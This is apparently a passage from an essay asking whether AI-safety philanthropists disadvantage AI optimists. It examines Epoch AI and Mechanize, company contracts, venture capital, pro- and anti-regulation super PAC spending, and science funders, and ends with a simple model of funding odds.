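The best-documented example is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and tries to forecast it. It launched in 2022, and *Announcing Epoch* said it would work closely with Open Philanthropy, which also supplied one of its advisers. Its *Our funding* page lists $13.3 million from Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and March 2025, and another $8.5 million in April 2025. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025.

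Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* names at least 20 employees, from senior researchers to a finance associate. Epoch says its staff are "split" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organisation itself is neutral.

Its director, Jaime Sevilla, described his views in a LessWrong discussion before April 2025. He took AI risks seriously, but had "drifted towards a more skeptical position on risk" over the previous two years. AI had developed more gradually than he once expected, and society's reaction to it had impressed him. He worried less about a violent takeover than about a few companies controlling AI and about how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the very long run. He favoured slightly faster development, though he felt nervous about it.

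That makes Sevilla a doubter but not clearly an AI optimist, because someone can worry more about concentrated power than about takeover without thinking takeover is very unlikely.

Three of his colleagues, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, seem to have gone further. One person who had listened to several of their podcasts concluded that they didn't accept the standard arguments for AI risk at all. Another commenter said Barnett had been very open about his contrarian views. Both accounts are secondhand, so a careful coder would check the recordings. But they suggest anyone at Open Philanthropy who followed Epoch's work could have found out that some of its best-known researchers were sceptics.

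Sevilla thought that the more outspoken people at Epoch tended to be more sceptical, although nobody there dismissed the risk entirely and some were very worried. If he was right, a coder who judged Epoch by what its staff said publicly would overestimate how sceptical the staff were as a whole.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

On 17 April 2025 the researchers Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they put the world's annual wages at about $60 trillion, predicted "vast abundance" from automating labour completely, and said they wanted this to happen as soon as possible. Mechanize says it builds simulated tasks that AI labs use to train their models, starting with software engineering.

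Mechanize's founders named six backers: the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* also lists Jeff Dean, a senior scientist at Google, who isn't on the company's own list. Signalbase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round* puts the amount raised at $9.1 million.

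Abramovitch is an example of the close overlap between AI investing and safety philanthropy. Tech Edition (2025) reports that he calls himself an effective altruist and said the Mechanize team had "thought deeper on AI than anyone I know". A year later he began leading the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme on Manifund that mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. Manifund's grant pages show his grants but not his stake in Mechanize, which many safety advocates consider harmful.

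Some of those advocates were furious. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor", according to Fortune. Oliver Habryka said it looked as though Epoch's research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work". Another critic claimed that the founders had "basically" taken Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea. When asked for evidence, the critic agreed that the funder hadn't knowingly supported Mechanize, and said only that Epoch's salaries had probably supported some of the early thinking.

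On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person asked whether Epoch might owe donors a refund if it had raised their money before its views changed. Another concluded that effective altruist organisations should hire people who share the movement's values. Others replied that Epoch had never promised to be a safety group, and that its funders could have asked about its staff's opinions if they cared.

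The suggestion about hiring is worrying because, if safety organisations began rejecting job applicants for being too relaxed about AI, optimists would lose access to the grants without any funder turning them down. The evidence would be in the employers' hiring records, so it would stay hidden even if funders published all their rejections. There is no sign that Epoch's donors asked it to screen applicants this way.

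The funders seem to have reacted more calmly than the people arguing online. In September 2026, 17 months after Mechanize launched, Coefficient Giving announced that it was giving Epoch $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Epoch's list shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October, which is almost exactly a third of the total and probably the first year's payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. Yafah Edelman, who leads Epoch's work on data and trends, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, the funding platform that Habryka announced.

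This is strong evidence that Coefficient doesn't avoid organisations with prominent doubters. Its staff had plenty of time to learn about Sevilla's views and the Mechanize affair, and they still recommended one of their larger AI grants. This evidence compares well with that from Belrose's grant because the doubts were public long before the decision.

But Coefficient is paying for data, benchmarks and economic research, all of which pessimists can use. Sevilla thought Open Philanthropy funded Epoch mainly to gather evidence for its own models of AI progress. Two senior people at Open Philanthropy had particularly praised a paper on how fast algorithms improve. He also said that Epoch had full editorial control and had turned down topics the funder's staff suggested. As a grantee he had reason to be polite about his funder, but his openness about the rest makes his claim of editorial control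 easier to believe.

Epoch's managers had also decided that the organisation would not discuss AI risk publicly. They disagreed about the risk, thought the evidence fell short of their standards, and feared alienating people sceptical of it. An optimist paid by Epoch could therefore argue with colleagues on a podcast, but the job did not include writing the case against AI doom.

### Companies as employers, customers and investments

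AI companies employ safety researchers too. No public list shows how much these researchers earn or what they think about extinction, though their names appear on papers. A researcher who leaves a grant-funded nonprofit for one of these companies no longer appears in philanthropic records.

Coefficient competes with leading AI companies for staff. It says that grantees may need to pay higher salaries to attract the best people, and that many employees of these companies could do more good by starting their own projects. A pessimist might take a pay cut to do that, but someone who thinks the companies are already handling the problem fairly well has less reason to leave. Company jobs could therefore leave fewer optimists among grant applicants, even if the companies hired without regard to opinion.

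Companies also pay safety-funded organisations for work. Epoch AI has had contracts or collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as with British and European government bodies and investment firms such as Bridgewater. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. Its list of these engagements describes the projects but not what each client paid, and may leave out those worth less than $30,000.

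The public depends on the parties to disclose contracts like these. Arab Times recounts a dispute over a benchmark that Epoch developed with OpenAI's support and that OpenAI used when it launched its o3 model. Epoch disclosed the support in December 2024, and critics thought it should have been more open. A coder who relied on grant lists would have seen a nonprofit funded by safety grants and missed OpenAI, a client with a large stake in AI progress.

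Coefficient has recently begun investing more in companies directly. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important work on AI safety happens at for-profit firms. By default, Coefficient will give any shares it receives to the foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. It expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Anyone studying how it treats optimists will then need to know which founders it backed as well as which grantees.

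Other safety funders also support businesses. Manifund reports that Macroscopic invests in companies in its areas of interest, and that Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that a call for work on global health in a world with transformative AI accepted proposals from some for-profit organisations.

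Two of the donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn later said that the company would have raised about as much without them, and that it is often hard to tell whether such decisions do good or harm. These investments wouldn't appear in a grant database, although they probably affected the course of AI more than most of the grants that do.

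### Venture capital

An AI optimist who wants to build something can look for investors. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known critics of AI doom predictions, left Meta at the end of 2025 to run his own AI company. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders vocally oppose strict AI regulation, has also given grants to open-source AI developers without taking shares.

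Public records of private investment are incomplete. An American start-up that sells shares privately usually files a short form with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form gives the size of the offering and the names of executives and directors, but not a full list of investors. The names of investors come from company announcements and journalists, which sometimes disagree, as they did over whether Jeff Dean invested in Mechanize. Like lists of grants, these forms also leave out people who sought money and didn't get it.

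Venture funding is also a poor indicator of anyone's opinion about extinction. Mechanize's founders were sceptics, but Anthropic's founders raised far more while warning about catastrophe. A count of optimists with venture funding would need to be compared with a count of pessimists who have it.

### Political money

Election records are much better, because American political committees must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. For individuals, the filings list the donor's employer and the amount and date of the donation. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) uses these filings to follow Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation of AI and national rules that would override state laws. The network is built around super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates.

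According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the group's four largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million in two equal payments, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who each gave $12.5 million. No grant database in AI safety gives this much detail about donors.

The filings still have gaps, some much like those in the grant lists. In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed finds only $80.8 million in the committees' filings. The rest could be pledges, donations to Build American AI, an affiliated advocacy group that doesn't have to disclose its donors, or both.

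The network also moves money between its own committees. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the main committee passed $20 million to its two party-focused arms, so adding up the committees' income could count that money twice. NOTUS found that the main committee had also sent $5 million to Build American AI in 2025. The spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

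The $80.8 million is about a fifth of what Coefficient gave to AI work in 2025. It shows that people who want AI to develop quickly have rich and determined allies, but it shows much less about whether AI optimists can find research money, since the network had spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races. Its biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending against him at more than $8.1 million.

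Safety advocates also spent money on that race. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

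A donation to Leading the Future is also not enough evidence to code the donor as an AI optimist. Donors may oppose state laws because the laws would cost their companies money, or because they think a national law would work better. Someone could oppose state laws for either reason and still worry about losing control of AI.

### Other philanthropy and public science

For an optimist who wants to do academic research, a science funder is probably a better place to look. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Manifund says that Schmidt Sciences' wider AI programme focuses more on using AI for good and speeding up AI progress. An optimist could fit comfortably into either part.

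Schmidt Sciences isn't entirely separate from the safety funders, though. The board advising its AI safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on AI timelines, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Schmidt Sciences doesn't accept unsolicited proposals for AI safety work. Its three calls for 2026 had closed by November, but it hadn't announced any winners, and its public directory of winners stopped at 2025.

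In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, a programme for university research on the interpretability, control and reliability of AI systems. Its latest call offers about $1.5 million over one year. Safety philanthropies fund many of the same subjects, so an optimist with a good interpretability project wouldn't have to rely on Coefficient. The National Science Foundation publishes descriptions of the projects it funds, which allowed Senate staff to search them, but its public records omit rejected proposals too.

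Companies also sometimes pay for outside research. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, set up the *AI Safety Fund*, worth more than $10 million, with the stated purpose of supporting independent research on the safety and security of the most advanced models. The fund now appears to be winding down. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund, and the AI training company Mercor has set aside $5 million for safety research. These programmes are open to optimists in principle, but proposals must be about making AI safer or more secure.

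Critics of AI's present harms can seek funding from foundations with broader social aims, such as Ford and MacArthur, which publish searchable lists of their grants. Those lists would help show whether a critic missing from Coefficient's database had found money elsewhere. They would be less useful for checking on AI optimists, who are often as sceptical of work on present harms as they are of predictions of doom.

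These sources of money leave very different records:

| Money | Usual public record | People it identifies | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to an organisation | Funder's database | Sometimes the project leader, rarely other staff | Usually |
| Job at an AI company | Staff pages and research papers | Many researchers | No |
| Contract | Announcements by either side | Usually only the organisations | Rarely |
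| Venture investment | Press release, sometimes a securities filing | Founders and some investors | Often |
| Political donation | Election filing | Donors, candidates and the first business paid | Yes |
| Government research grant | Award database | Usually the lead researcher | Yes |

Combining these kinds of funding would give a fuller picture of how doubters earn a living, but the total would be misleading because a $5 million investment buys part of a company, a $5 million grant doesn't have to be repaid, and a $5 million advertising campaign may not pay a single researcher.

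The sources aren't fully independent either. The Next Web points out that money for AI safety increasingly comes from the same few AI companies, through founders' and employees' shares or corporate budgets. If those companies lost much of their value, several apparently separate sources could shrink at once, for optimists and pessimists alike.

### Disadvantage and bias

Industry support for AI optimists doesn't show that safety funders are unbiased, because a funder can be biased against people who are doing very well elsewhere. Defenders of these funders sometimes argue that optimists have the whole AI industry behind them, which has some force against the claim that optimists are at a disadvantage overall. Someone with a well-paid job at an AI company isn't poor, and someone whose allies can raise $80 million for an election hasn't been silenced.

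Suppose that optimists and pessimists with equally good projects each apply once to a safety funder and once to other sources, and that the decisions are independent. If the safety funder accepts a share *s* of a group and the others accept a share *o*, the group's chance of getting money from at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*)

| Case | Group | Safety funder accepts | Others accept | At least one accepts |
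|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased safety funder | Optimists | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| | Pessimists | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Fair safety funder | Optimists | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| | Pessimists | 10% | 10% | 19% |

In the first case, the safety funder halves the optimists' chances because of their opinions, but they are still more likely than the pessimists to get money somewhere. In the second, the safety funder treats everyone alike, and the optimists do worse because of other people's decisions. An optimist in the second case could fairly complain about research funding in general, but not about the safety funder.

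Outside money also affects who applies. In the earlier example, applying made sense if the chance of winning was above 8%. A company job that cut the gain from a grant from $25,000 to $10,000 would raise that threshold to 20%, so it would make sense for an optimist with such an offer not to apply to a fair funder that accepted 10% of applicants. If companies made more of these offers to optimists than to pessimists, few optimists would appear on the funder's list.

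It is uncertain whether companies do this. They hire plenty of pessimists, and safety researchers with the right technical skills can probably get very good offers whatever they believe. The argument applies best to people like the Mechanize founders, whose optimism made them want to build a product that a pessimist might refuse to work on. It applies less well to philosophers or social scientists who think the danger is exaggerated, because few AI companies would hire them to write about it.

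The type of work matters as much as the amount of money. Suppose an optimist wants to spend three years studying whether AI systems are likely to stay under human control. A venture capitalist would have little reason to pay, because competitors could read the results for free and there would be nothing to sell. A lobbying group would want to know the answer in advance, which an honest researcher couldn't promise.

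Epoch and Mechanize are a small test of this reasoning. At Mechanize, investors paid Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil to make training tasks for AI labs, but philanthropists had provided most of the money for their research at Epoch. Companies and investment firms also bought research from Epoch, including benchmarks, model evaluations and a study of trends in AI training, but none of the paid projects Epoch describes is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Robin Hanson likewise found nobody to support his futurist research until Open Philanthropy did.

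AI companies have a commercial interest in showing that their products are safe, so some might pay for research into why the risk is low. But many readers would distrust the findings, as they would a tobacco company's research on smoking. Coefficient is giving away its shares in AI companies because it faces a milder version of the same problem. An optimist who wants to persuade people outside the industry therefore has good reason to prefer a safety funder's grant, even if it is much smaller than a company salary.

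Optimists who want to build products or run campaigns can probably manage without safety grants. Those who want to do independent research on the size of the risk have far fewer alternatives, so they have the most to lose if a safety funder is biased. Someone with access to a funder's applications could ask all applicants what other offers they had, then compare optimists and pessimists who proposed similar work. This would show how much each group lost by being rejected, but not whether the rejections were fair.
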